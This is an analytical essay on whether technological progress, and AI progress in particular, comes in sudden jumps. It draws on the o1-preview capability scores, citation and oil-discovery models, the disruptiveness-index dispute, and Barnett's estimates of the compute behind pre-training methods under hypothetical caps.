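A new technology can produce a jump on one measure before it is useful. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) argues that the first version of a new device or capability almost always has little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save its first patient, and the first laser didn't make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, which produced the jump of 2,085 years, failed within weeks. Grace calculates that even while the cable worked, a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

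Korzekwa's explanation is that people trying to reach a milestone concentrate on the few features they need and give up others. The crew of the first non-stop transatlantic flight, for example, used a modified bomber and needed range far more than the ability to carry bombs. A designer who insists on a practical machine from the start has a harder problem and learns less. Theodore Maiman was the first to build a laser partly because his competitors pursued designs that had clearer practical uses but were much harder to get right.

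The atomic bomb is his clearest exception. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little material to experiment with, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. He suggests that a multi-billion-dollar government effort might do the same with a new AI capability.

Korzekwa acknowledges that his sample is weak. Most of his cases began as candidates for the jumps project, so they came from public suggestions, and the project then favoured advances with clear metrics. He had looked for counterexamples but had not analysed them statistically. He put the chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong at roughly 50%. Three of these patterns are that progress often speeds up after a major advance, that it has usually already been speeding up before one, and that experts disagree about what will work until somebody succeeds.

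Another problem with the pattern of poor first versions is that a historian can usually find one by looking back far enough. If the history of the steam engine starts with Thomas Newcomen's, the first version was good enough to pump water out of coal mines, but if it starts with the steam devices of the previous decades, the first version was nearly useless. Testing the pattern would require a rule for identifying the first version without considering how well it worked. Still, most of the individual examples are hard to dispute. They are relevant to Patel's question about how a small laboratory could recognise the next transformer, because a disappointing first test is weak evidence against an idea if even successful inventions usually start out poor.

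### Was OpenAI's first reasoning model a jump?

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, is a recent case on which to try the method. It was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a scale that combines results from nearly 40 AI tests. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

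In Epoch AI's 2026 table, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130.0 and o1-preview 135.8. The record rose by 3.8 points in the 1.27 years between the first two models, or 3.0 points a year. At that rate, the next 5.8 points would have taken 1.9 years, but they took 0.2 years. This put o1-preview about 1.7 years ahead of the trend, far below the project's ten-year threshold.

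That threshold is very hard to meet in a field that moves this fast. To pass it, o1-preview would have needed a score of about 161, which no model in the table reached until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. One unusually large ship might have been enough for a ten-year jump in ship size, but OpenAI would have had to skip several generations of models to produce a jump that large in this index.

The answer also changes with the stretch of trend used for comparison:

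| Source of the earlier rate | Points a year | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 1.7 years |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 0.3 years |
| Epoch AI's estimate for the period before April 2024 | About 8 | 0.5 years |
| GPT-4 at 129.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.4 | 14 years |

GPT-4 held the top place for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI. The record then began to climb quickly. Starting the trend with a model so far ahead makes the rate of progress after it look slow and o1-preview's jump look large. The case in the last row of the table is unlikely, but the data don't exclude it. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and a true score near the top of that range would mean almost no progress before o1-preview. By the project's standards, the trend is probably too short and uncertain for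 any jump in it to be robust.

A change in the rate of progress fits these data better than a single jump. Epoch AI estimates that the index sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. In a separate analysis of four measures of AI capability, Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up in three, each described best by two separate straight lines. The new rate also mattered more than the first jump in superconductors, but in AI the faster period seems to have begun before the model that people associate with it.

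### How the metric can reverse the verdict

The same model could count as a large jump on a different metric. The distance between 130 and 136 on the index depends on how its designers combined the tests. Stretching one part of the scale would keep every model in the same order but change the number of years between them. On a single test, the size of a jump depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each test, in which scores rise slowly at first as models improve, then quickly, then slowly again. If the best models score close to zero, a moderate gain in ability can produce a large jump in the score. If they already score 96% and have been gaining two points a year, a new model can be at most two years ahead of the trend.

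The size of a jump can depend heavily on how progress is measured. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI system does jobs of 100 steps, and one mistake ruins the job. Its chance of getting each step right rises from 94% to 95% in one year and to 99% in the next. On a straight-line trend, the second year's gain would have taken four years, so the system is three years ahead. But the share of jobs it completes rises from 0.2% to 0.6% in the first year and to 37% in the second, which puts it 92 years ahead of a straight-line trend in that measure.

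Fitting an exponential curve to the completed jobs would reduce the jump to about three years. AI Impacts leans towards exponential curves when a trend is ambiguous, so its researchers might well have recorded no jump. But an employer waiting for a system that could finish the work would have seen almost no progress one year and a great deal the next. In the 38 historical trends, too, jumps were much more common in some kinds of metric than in others. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps of at least ten years per trend among those that tracked a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, compared with 0.7 among the rest. Anyone who uses this history to estimate the chance of a jump in AI therefore has to decide first which kind of metric they are forecasting.

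## Citation, patent and discovery records: do the large advances come first?

Citation and patent databases list millions of advances, most of which no historian would choose to write about. Researchers can use these records to study how unequal advances are in size and whether the large ones come early in a field's history, though the records have errors of their own.

### How unequal advances are

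A few papers receive a large share of all citations. In 2008, Filippo Radicchi and colleagues found that citation counts within one field and year roughly follow a lognormal curve, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. With the spread they estimated, the median paper gets about half the average number of citations, and the top 10% of papers get 44% of the total. The value of inventions can be even more unequal. In 2000, F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff compared eight collections of inventions and innovations and found that the most profitable 10% of each collection earned 48% to 93% of its returns.

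Even with this much inequality, a single advance may account for little of a large field's total. Among 10,000 papers whose citations follow Radicchi's curve, the most cited would typically have about 40 times the average number of citations, or 0.4% of the total. Among ten such papers, the most cited would typically have about a third of the total. A tenth of all inventions can therefore produce most of the value while progress stays smooth, as long as that tenth contains hundreds of inventions.

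In 2018, the economist Robin Hanson applied citation curves to AI. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that became extremely strong at Go without studying human games, as evidence that one research project can produce a huge gain. Hanson replied that one large gain, like one large earthquake, should hardly change anyone's estimate of how large such events usually are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He suggested looking instead at citations, which follow nearly the same curve in most disciplines once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. Hanson reasoned that a field with unusually large advances should have unusually unequal citations. He predicted that recent machine learning would look much like other fields, and invited others to check.

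Hanson also noted the objection that citations may depend on an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. Suppose one field makes advances of sizes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another makes advances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500. If the best paper in each gets 100 citations, the second best gets 50, and so on, the two fields will have identical citation records. He thought this would be a surprising way for citations to work.

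The similarity of citation curves across fields may be less surprising than Hanson thought. A later paper normally lists an earlier one once, however much it owes to it, so an advance 100 times as large can't easily collect 100 times as many citations. Researchers also tend to cite papers that already have many citations, which could produce similar curves in every field even if the advances differed greatly in size. Similar citation curves are therefore only weak evidence that AI's advances resemble those of other fields. Hanson asked whether the distribution of patent values differs by topic, which would be a better test because monetary value isn't limited in this way. The range of 48% to 93% suggests that collections of inventions differ, but the eight collections also differed in how their inventions were chosen and valued.

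One reader of Hanson's argument raised a separate problem. Many small improvements went into the first atomic bomb, and none of them produced a nuclear explosion without the others, so even perfect data on the size of each paper's contribution would not show how suddenly the finished product arrived.

### Why oil companies find large fields first

Whether large advances come first is a question about the order of discovery, which oil geologists have modeled precisely. In *Sampling proportional to random size*, the chance that a deposit is the next one found equals its size divided by the total size of all the deposits still undiscovered. Once explorers find a deposit, it leaves the pool. E. Barouch and G. M. Kaufman used this model of size-biased sampling without replacement to estimate how much recoverable oil remained.

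Suppose a region has three fields, of sizes 10, 5 and 1. Explorers find the largest first with probability 10/16, the middle one with probability 5/16 and the smallest with probability 1/16. The average size of the first find is therefore (10 × 10 + 5 × 5 + 1 × 1)/16, or about 7.9. If the largest comes first, the next find is the field of size 5 with probability 5/6. Working through all six possible orders gives the following chances.

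| | Field of size 10 | Field of size 5 | Field of size 1 | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First find | 62.5% | 31.3% | 6.3% | 7.9 |
| Second find | 32.6% | 54.2% | 13.3% | 6.1 |
| Last find | 4.9% | 14.6% | 80.5% | 2.0 |

The finds shrink on average even though explorers get no worse at their work. But they find the three fields in order from largest to smallest only 52% of the time, and in about one region in twenty they find the largest last.

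Some geologists model a field's chance of discovery as proportional to its size raised to a power. With a power of zero, the order is random, so the average size is 5.3 for every find. With a power of one half, the first find averages 6.8 and the last 3.3. A fairly high power makes sense for oil because a large field usually lies under more ground, so a drill is more likely to hit it. An important idea isn't obviously a bigger target than a trivial one. Scientists do aim for important results, but if they are poor at guessing which lines of work will lead to them, the power for ideas could be close to zero.

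Records of oil exploration mostly fit the model. *Observed oil and gas field size distributions* (1988) reports strong evidence that explorers tend to find larger fields earlier than they would by random sampling. It adds that companies may not develop or report small fields that would lose money, so the record can exaggerate the size of typical finds. *Forecasting future oil production in Norway and the UK* (2014) reports that companies have found most of the giant fields there but are still finding small ones. *Has the Largest Field Been Discovered Yet?* (Kaufman, Faith and Schuenemeyer, 2016) reports that forecasting methods without size-biased sampling give substantially different predictions of the number and sizes of the remaining deposits.

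American giant oil fields fit this pattern less well. Oil & Gas Journal's *Giant US oil fields evaluated by trap type, reservoir parameters, other properties* covers about 370 of them, discovered between 1871 and 1991. By the end of 1934, explorers had found 44% of the fields and half the giants' reserves, nearly the same result as a random order would have given. This is partly because the list leaves out small fields, so it can't show the contrast between giants and the rest. But the best year for new reserves was 1967, when five fields supplied 10.7% of the total, so anyone who had concluded by 1960 that the big finds were over would have been badly wrong. Most of the 1967 reserves were presumably at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska.

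### Asteroids, mammals and chemical elements

Arbesman (2009), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, looked for a similar pattern in science. He assumed large asteroids and large mammals are easier to find than small ones, and light chemical elements easier than heavy ones, which tend to be rare or unstable. He fitted a steady rate of decline to the average ease of discovery for each year.

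| Discoveries | Measure of ease | Period | Yearly decline | Time to halve | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Diameter | 1802–2008 | 2.5% | 28 years | 93% |
| Mammals | Weight | 1760–2003 | 2.6% | 27 years | 31% |
| Elements | 1 divided by atomic weight | 1669–2006 | 0.7% | 93 years | 35% |

The number of discoveries didn't fall in the same way. Over the whole period, scientists described about 250 new mammal species and found about four new elements per decade, and the number of known asteroids grew roughly exponentially. Arbesman explains this with the model D(t) = O(t) × E(t), in which D is discoveries per year, O is scientific output and E is the ease of discovery. If ease halves while output doubles, the rate of discovery stays the same. Discoveries can therefore continue at a steady rate even as they become harder to make. Estimates that research productivity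 is falling are based on the same idea.

The asteroid data fit the curve very well, but the other two fits are loose. Arbesman also acknowledges that the mammal trend may arise simply because most mammals are small. The element data begin in 1669, so they omit gold, lead and mercury, heavy elements known since ancient times. Helium is the second-lightest element, yet chemists isolated it about a century after they discovered uranium.

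Ease of discovery is also different from importance. A new species of shrew may teach zoologists more than a new species of deer, and a small asteroid on course for Earth matters more than a large one that stays between Mars and Jupiter. Arbesman's records support the claim that easy discoveries come first, which is nearly true by definition, but they provide much less evidence about whether important discoveries come first.

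### New tools and new ground

The oil model also assumes that every deposit can be found from the start, but many ideas become accessible only after somebody builds a new tool or makes another discovery. Suppose researchers have already found the ideas of sizes 10 and 5 from the example, leaving only the idea of size 1. A new instrument then makes three more accessible, of sizes 20, 8 and 2. Under the same rule, the next discovery averages 15.1, almost twice the average for the first discovery in the original set.

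De Solla Price, who compared scientists to blindfolded people reaching for apples, thought that fields do sometimes restart like this. *Big and Small* (2010) reports his view that exponential growth in a field eventually reaches a ceiling, after which the field may die out or a change in technology may start a new period of growth. Refining the existing technology isn't enough to sustain growth. Even oil exploration partly works this way, since companies found only about a quarter of the giant American oil fields before they had seismic prospecting, which uses sound waves to map underground rock.

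In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that the more important fundamental laws and facts of physical science "have all been discovered". Relativity and quantum mechanics followed within a few decades. Like Rutherford's, this bad forecast is hand-picked, but it shows how physicists could run short of large discoveries within reach of their current methods while much larger ones remained.

If new tools matter this much, a field's age may be a poor guide to the size of its remaining discoveries. AlexNet appeared more than fifty years after AI research began, but only a few years after GPUs became practical for general computing.

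### Comparing Nobel prizes

Collison and Nielsen (2018), in *Science is getting less bang for its buck*, tried to measure importance by asking scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields. A physicist might choose between the Compton effect, which won a prize in 1927, and giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007. They used these choices to estimate how likely scientists were to prefer a discovery from one decade to a discovery from another. Physicists rated the discoveries of the 1910s to 1930s especially highly. Ratings by chemists and biomedical scientists did not show the same decline over time and may have slightly favored later work. Because the number of scientists and their funding had grown enormously, Collison and Nielsen concluded that science was producing less for each dollar.

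The survey is better evidence about returns to spending than about the order of discoveries. If ratings stay level while spending rises a hundredfold, each discovery costs more but is no smaller. Only the physics results look much like the oil model, and one field's golden age could be due to new tools as easily as to the early discovery of its best ideas.

Late recognition could also make recent work look smaller. Suppose two discoveries are equally important, and each leads to one major application every five years for fifty years. By 2018, a discovery from 1938 would have produced all ten of its applications, but one from 1988 only six. A physicist comparing them by their known consequences would rank the older one higher. She may also have studied the older one as a student, while the newer one may not have reached the textbooks.

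Recognition seems to have slowed. Clancy reports in *Science is getting harder* that before the 1970s about 90% of Nobel awards went to papers published in the previous twenty years, and that by 2015 the share was closer to 50%. Collison and Nielsen ended their graph with the 1980s because, by their count, only three discoveries made since 1990 had won prizes. They thought this shortage suggested slower progress. Their count looks too low, since the physics prize alone had already rewarded Bose–Einstein condensation (1995), the accelerating expansion of the universe (1998), graphene (2004) and the detection of gravitational waves (2015). But the delay has lengthened, and that needs an explanation.

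UnHerd, a British magazine, describes two possible explanations for the growing delay between discoveries and prizes. Committees may be waiting longer to judge a discovery's significance, or fewer breakthroughs may demand immediate recognition. A third possibility is that more discoveries deserve a prize. If four deserving discoveries appear each year and the committee can reward only one, the backlog grows by three a year, and winners get steadily older even if science is speeding up. A backlog should also make the committee choosier, which would raise the average quality of winners if it could identify the best ones, so the low ratings for later physics are harder to dismiss.

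Delays in giving awards can favor recent work. If committees quickly reward the most obviously important discoveries and leave the rest for later, the few recent winners will be unusually impressive. The direction of the bias depends on whether the discoveries that wait longest are mostly minor, or mostly major but not yet understood.

### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk avoided prize committees by studying 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. In *Nature* in 2023, they reported that both had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. A paper counts as disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on. To calculate its score, one looks at the papers published in the next five years and counts three groups: F papers cite it but none of its references, B papers cite both,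 and R papers cite only its references. Then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite the new paper but none of its references, twelve cite only its references and two cite both, its score is (6 − 2)/20 = 0.2.

If a paper has no references, B and R must both be zero, so a single citation gives it a perfect score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with that score in the data. A software bug had hidden them from the graphs of score distributions that Park and colleagues published, but they were still included in the averages. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents with perfect scores and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and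 98 of the patents did have references. Entries like these were a larger share of the older records, so the errors made old work look more disruptive than it was. When Holst and colleagues removed everything with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

Removing papers because of their score is selection on the outcome. It removes any paper that deserved a 1, and cutting off the highest scores tends to flatten a trend, as it did with the twelve invented projects. Holst and colleagues partly answer this objection. In SciSciNet, the open database they used, 97% of the papers that scored 1 had no recorded references, and removing only those had nearly the same effect as removing every paper that scored 1.

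But Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, show that SciSciNet has serious problems. At least a fifth of the entries they could match to another database were not research. The entries without references included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's series. Of the 100 papers in Holst's sample, 48 also appeared in Web of Science, the main database behind the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. The sample is therefore poor evidence about errors in the data Park and his co-authors used.

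Park and colleagues also excluded all papers without references from SciSciNet and still found that the average paper's disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. In Web of Science, the disruptiveness score fell by 0.082 in a statistical model that allows for missing references, close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). The size of the decline is a better argument than its statistical significance, which Park and colleagues emphasize, because with more than 20 million papers even a trivial decline would be significant.

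*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026. The critics' title was now more cautious, saying that data errors "can partially drive" the measured decline. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, nevertheless announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, though his colleague Vincent Ginis added that this doesn't mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that the decline was still large. *The Economist* concluded that the question remains open.

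Fixing the missing references would not settle the question, because papers now cite more earlier work than they used to. Suppose the paper with a score of 0.2 had a longer reference list, and 32 later papers, rather than 12, cited only its references. Its score would fall to 4/40 = 0.1 even though its influence was the same. The Economist reports that when Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), critics of the index, allowed for this "citation inflation", they found that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) describes work by Macher and colleagues, who corrected missing patent citations and found rising disruption in several areas central to information technology.

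Park and colleagues reply that nearly 100 studies have found a decline, some using text or economic data instead of citations. The studies that avoid citations deserve the most weight. Many of the others use versions of the same index, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent studies would be. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists declines in fields from physics to radiology, while *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects the measure.

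A real decline in the average would still be weak evidence that large advances come first. If a field publishes 100 papers one year and 1,000 in a later year, and five are highly disruptive each time, the share falls from 5% to 0.5% without any loss of large advances. A paper can also be very important without displacing earlier work, for instance by making an old theory useful. The five-year limit gives old and new papers equal time to collect citations, but if researchers now take longer to notice important work, the index will miss more of the influence of recent papers.

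Evidence from individual fields is more relevant to early discovery, but it is mixed. One study in the 2026 inventory found that early papers in information science tended to be more disruptive, and attributed this to their being more likely to challenge existing ideas. Park and colleagues cite other studies in which disruptiveness rose in young or fast-changing fields, including AI and fetal surgery. If the large advances came first, disruptiveness should have started high in those fields and then fallen.

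### Small fields and large jumps

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues instead that large jumps are possible when few people work on a problem, but that most progress becomes gradual once the problem attracts a lot of money and effort. On this view, an old field could still produce a jump if it were neglected. The citation arithmetic gives one reason to expect smaller jumps in crowded fields, since the largest of ten advances accounts for about a third of the total and the largest of 10,000 accounts for 0.4%. Another reason is that crowded fields have fewer easy improvements left unnoticed.

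In a 2021 discussion with Christiano and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Yudkowsky objected that trends in other technologies have little to do with when a new kind of machine starts to work. "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly," he wrote. Cotra replied that Christiano's claim is about measures that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. The first flight hardly affected that cost, and aircraft needed a long period of investment before they changed the travel industry. Grace found that jumps were much more common in single features, such as the size of a ship, which gives this reply some support.

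Yudkowsky and Christiano had a more specific argument about EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of experience. By one estimate, it needed only a quarter as much experience as the previous method. Yudkowsky at first thought this might refute Christiano's view. Christiano answered that few people had been working on this problem. He also roughly guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was not very surprising. Yudkowsky replied that the first AI capable of transforming the world might also come from a line of research that few people had been pursuing.

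Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about when such an AI would attract large investment. Christiano expects enormous investment in anything close to it well in advance, because even a mediocre version would be valuable. He thinks a small group with a promising result would soon grow, and investors would see its poor early versions improving. Yudkowsky thinks the early versions might be too weak to attract much money until very late. In his view, investors could keep improving whatever was most profitable at the time, while a less useful method was about to overtake it.

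Smooth progress in crowded fields is also weaker evidence for Christiano's view than it appears. *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* gives the example of batch normalisation, a method that makes neural networks easier to train. Removing it from later image-recognition systems would have made them much worse, yet the paper that introduced it reduced the record error only from 4.94% to 4.82%. According to the post, researchers often stop improving a system once it beats the record. If so, a large idea can look like a small step because nobody had a reason to use all of it at once. Smooth progress may also cause crowding rather than result from it, with problems that offer many small improvements attracting more people because ordinary researchers can make progress on them.

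Testing Christiano's claim requires deciding who belongs to a field. In 1903 few people were building aeroplanes, more were working on flight if balloons and airships are included, and far more were working on transport, so whether the Wrights succeeded in a small field or a large one depends on the definition. Similarly, when a start-up beats a large software company, its field was crowded if it includes all software, but perhaps not if it includes only the start-up's kind of product. A critic of the claim could always choose the broad definition, and a defender the narrow one. A test using start-ups would also have to count those that failed.

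A fair test would choose the measures first, count the people and money devoted to improving each one, and only then look for jumps. This is possible with old records but harder for a forecast. Thousands of researchers may be working on AI while a dozen work on the method that turns out to matter, and people may agree on who those dozen were only after the method succeeds.

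## How much computing power AI's main methods needed when they were found

People argue less about which methods matter once a model is finished, because its developers can list the ones they used. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, used such lists to estimate how much computing power researchers had used on 36 methods when they first published them. Like Project Hindsight's teams, he started with finished products and traced their parts back to the original research. He chose Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were among the most capable openly available language models when they came out in 2024.

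### How Barnett built the catalogue

The 36 methods all concern pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. They range from the transformer to ways of removing duplicate lines from web pages and dividing training among thousands of processors. Barnett looked at three generations of Llama and two of DeepSeek, and included a method only if the models' developers had used it or cited it as the inspiration for something they used. This is a better way to choose cases than picking breakthroughs, because most of the methods included this way are little known outside the field.

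For each method, he estimated the total operations and the hardware capacity used for the experiments in the original paper. Total operations are the FLOP used to train every model in the paper, including those trained only to test the effect of changing one component. Hardware capacity is how many trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) the researchers' processors could perform. An H100, one of Nvidia's main GPUs for AI, can perform about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

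Finding a method can take a lot of hardware but almost no operations. ZeRO, for example, spreads a model's memory across many processors without changing the mathematics of training, so its inventors didn't have to train a whole model to know that the result would be the same. However, they tested the method on processors with a combined capacity of 50,000 TFLOP/s. Nine of the 36 methods used a negligible number of operations.

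Among the other 27, total operations grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). The computing power a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost of the experiments behind a typical method roughly doubled every year. These trends don't prove that later ideas needed more compute, because researchers with bigger machines tend to run bigger experiments. Barnett found that total operations rose with the hardware available.

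### What compute caps would have allowed

Barnett then calculated how many of the methods would have been possible if a regulator had limited researchers' compute. Limiting total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting hardware to eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He adds that his method overstates their effect, because researchers under a cap could economise or run their machines for longer.

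The overall figure is about half, but the share changed greatly over time. The table below counts the entries in his appendix that fall under a cap of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly GPT-2's training compute.

| Date of method | Methods in the catalogue | Methods under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 8 (62%) |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

How methods entered the catalogue may explain part of this trend. A method published in 2024 could appear only if the developers of Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 adopted it within months, which favours their own work. At least six of the eight 2024 entries came from Meta or DeepSeek, which had large computers. Two of the eight are also retests or adaptations of methods already on the list. A method that needed little computing power and was published by a university that year might have reached a later model without entering Barnett's sample.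 The same bias could inflate his estimates of yearly growth.

The experiments of 2024 were still small compared with the largest training runs of the time, though a small laboratory could not have afforded them. Sanderson and colleagues report that the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. If the GPUs ran at a third of their maximum speed, that comes to about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's experiments on how to divide compute between model size and data for Llama 3 used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, or about 0.2% of that. By the same calculation, DeepSeek's experiments with multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words ahead, used about 5% as much compute as the final run for DeepSeek-V3.

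The hardware result is less certain than the result for operations, because only 23 of the 36 entries include a hardware figure, and none of those dates from 2024. Thirteen of the 23 are clearly under a cap of eight H100s, and one is almost exactly at it. Depending on the 13 missing entries, the share of all 36 that met the cap could be anywhere from 36% to 75%. The lower part of that range is more likely, since 12 of the 13 papers without a hardware figure used more than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s running at a third of their maximum speed would take about 14 months to complete experiments totalling 10²³ FLOP. Between 12 and 14 of the methods would have fit under both the hardware and operations caps.

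If the growth continued to 2028, the median method that needed more than negligible compute would need 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware capacity would equal about 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that caps at those levels might slow progress, though they would be between a tenth and a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

### Secret methods and later stages of training

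The catalogue leaves out methods that companies keep secret. According to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, every leading AI company regularly discovers methods that multiply its effective compute, often by about 1.2, sometimes by about 2 and occasionally by about 10. Nobody outside these companies knows how large the experiments behind those methods were. Companies with huge clusters may need huge experiments to find anything new, or they may use the clusters to run more small experiments.

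Barnett also excludes post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models such as o1-preview. He thinks post-training methods may have needed less compute to develop, because post-training has usually used less, but that this could change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

As in Project Hindsight, every method counts equally, so the transformer counts as much as a better way of removing duplicate text. If the most valuable methods needed unusually large experiments, a cap on computing power that still allowed half the methods to be found could have prevented most of the progress.

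### Four quantities behind one figure

Each of Barnett's figures is the compute reported in the first paper about a method. Readers can easily mistake it for the compute that was strictly necessary, the compute spent on failed attempts, or the compute needed to confirm the method at full size. These amounts can differ widely, as the transformer shows.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) trained all the models in *Attention Is All You Need* on one machine with eight P100 GPUs, far fewer than Sutskever's limit of 64. The smaller "base" model took 12 hours and the "big" one 3.5 days. They put the training compute at 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the base model and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for the big one, which would require each GPU to perform 9.5 trillion operations a second throughout, about 90% of the maximum speed in Barnett's hardware figure. Real training is usually much less efficient, so the true number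 of operations was probably lower. Barnett's total for the paper, including the smaller tests, is 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The strictly necessary compute may have been much less than this. With 8% of Barnett's total, the base model beat every earlier system in the paper's English-to-German comparison, including combinations of several models. In English-to-French translation, only the big model beat the best earlier systems. The necessary compute therefore depends on how much evidence people would have needed before they took the idea seriously.

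The compute spent on failed attempts is unknown. "Attention Is All You Need" credits Niki Parmar, one of its authors, with evaluating "countless model variants". If 100 variants went unreported and each used as much compute as the base model, together they would have used eight times Barnett's total.

Confirming that the transformer worked at full size took longer, because its success at translation didn't show that it would be a good basis for much larger, general-purpose language models. GPT-2 alone used about 50 times as much compute as all the experiments in the 2017 paper. But not all of that compute should count as testing the transformer, since OpenAI also got a useful model out of it.

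Barnett describes his totals as lower bounds on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed. The few published figures for unreported work vary widely. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) reports about 550 hours on single A100 GPUs and 100 hours on machines with four H100s, and estimates that setup, preliminary tests and failures took very roughly the same again. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) describes an automated search for a better network design that ran for 979 million training steps, more than 3,000 times the 300,000 steps it took to train the resulting base model.

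Company accounts suggest that work other than final training runs is expensive, but they don't break down spending on that work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over slightly later periods. The rest paid for failed ideas, but also for successful experiments, rehearsals for final runs, generated training data and models that the companies never released. Experiments often use GPUs less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of computing operations may be smaller than their share of spending.

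### Methods that worked only in small tests

Barnett's catalogue includes only methods that developers adopted. About half of them came from experiments that needed little computing power, but this doesn't show how often such experiments lead to useful methods. The invented list of ten famous ideas has the same limitation.

Researchers have assembled partial lists of methods that looked good at first, whether or not they worked later. Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, retested more than 40 published changes to the transformer using the same code and training procedure. Most produced no improvement. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) did the same for 20 newer changes in models with 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Only two passed a statistical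 test that accounted for the number of comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, one of those two broke down in all three training runs.

On these numbers, a published improvement to the transformer has perhaps a one in ten chance of clearly working in someone else's model, and a lower chance of still working in a larger one. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because a good method can miss a strict threshold by bad luck or need training settings other than the shared ones. But researchers had judged all these ideas worth publishing, so the success rate among everything they tried must be lower, unless they discarded many good ideas after small tests.

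Optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training, show how hard it is to tell whether an idea is bad or was tested badly. Barnett's catalogue includes AdamW, a 2017 optimizer whose original experiments needed only 1.76 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, but not the many rivals reported to improve on it. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and found that much of the rivals' reported advantage came from inadequate tuning. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, a smaller advantage than they had in smaller models. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that one group of optimizers beat AdamW in small models trained with large batches of data, but lost that advantage as the models grew.

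Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, reached a more favourable result by changing how they adjusted the training settings for larger models. Three of the rival optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, though this advantage quickly vanished when the settings were adjusted by the wrong rules. Some ideas that seem to have failed at larger scale may therefore be good ones that nobody scaled up correctly, and a list of failures would need checking as carefully as a list of successes.

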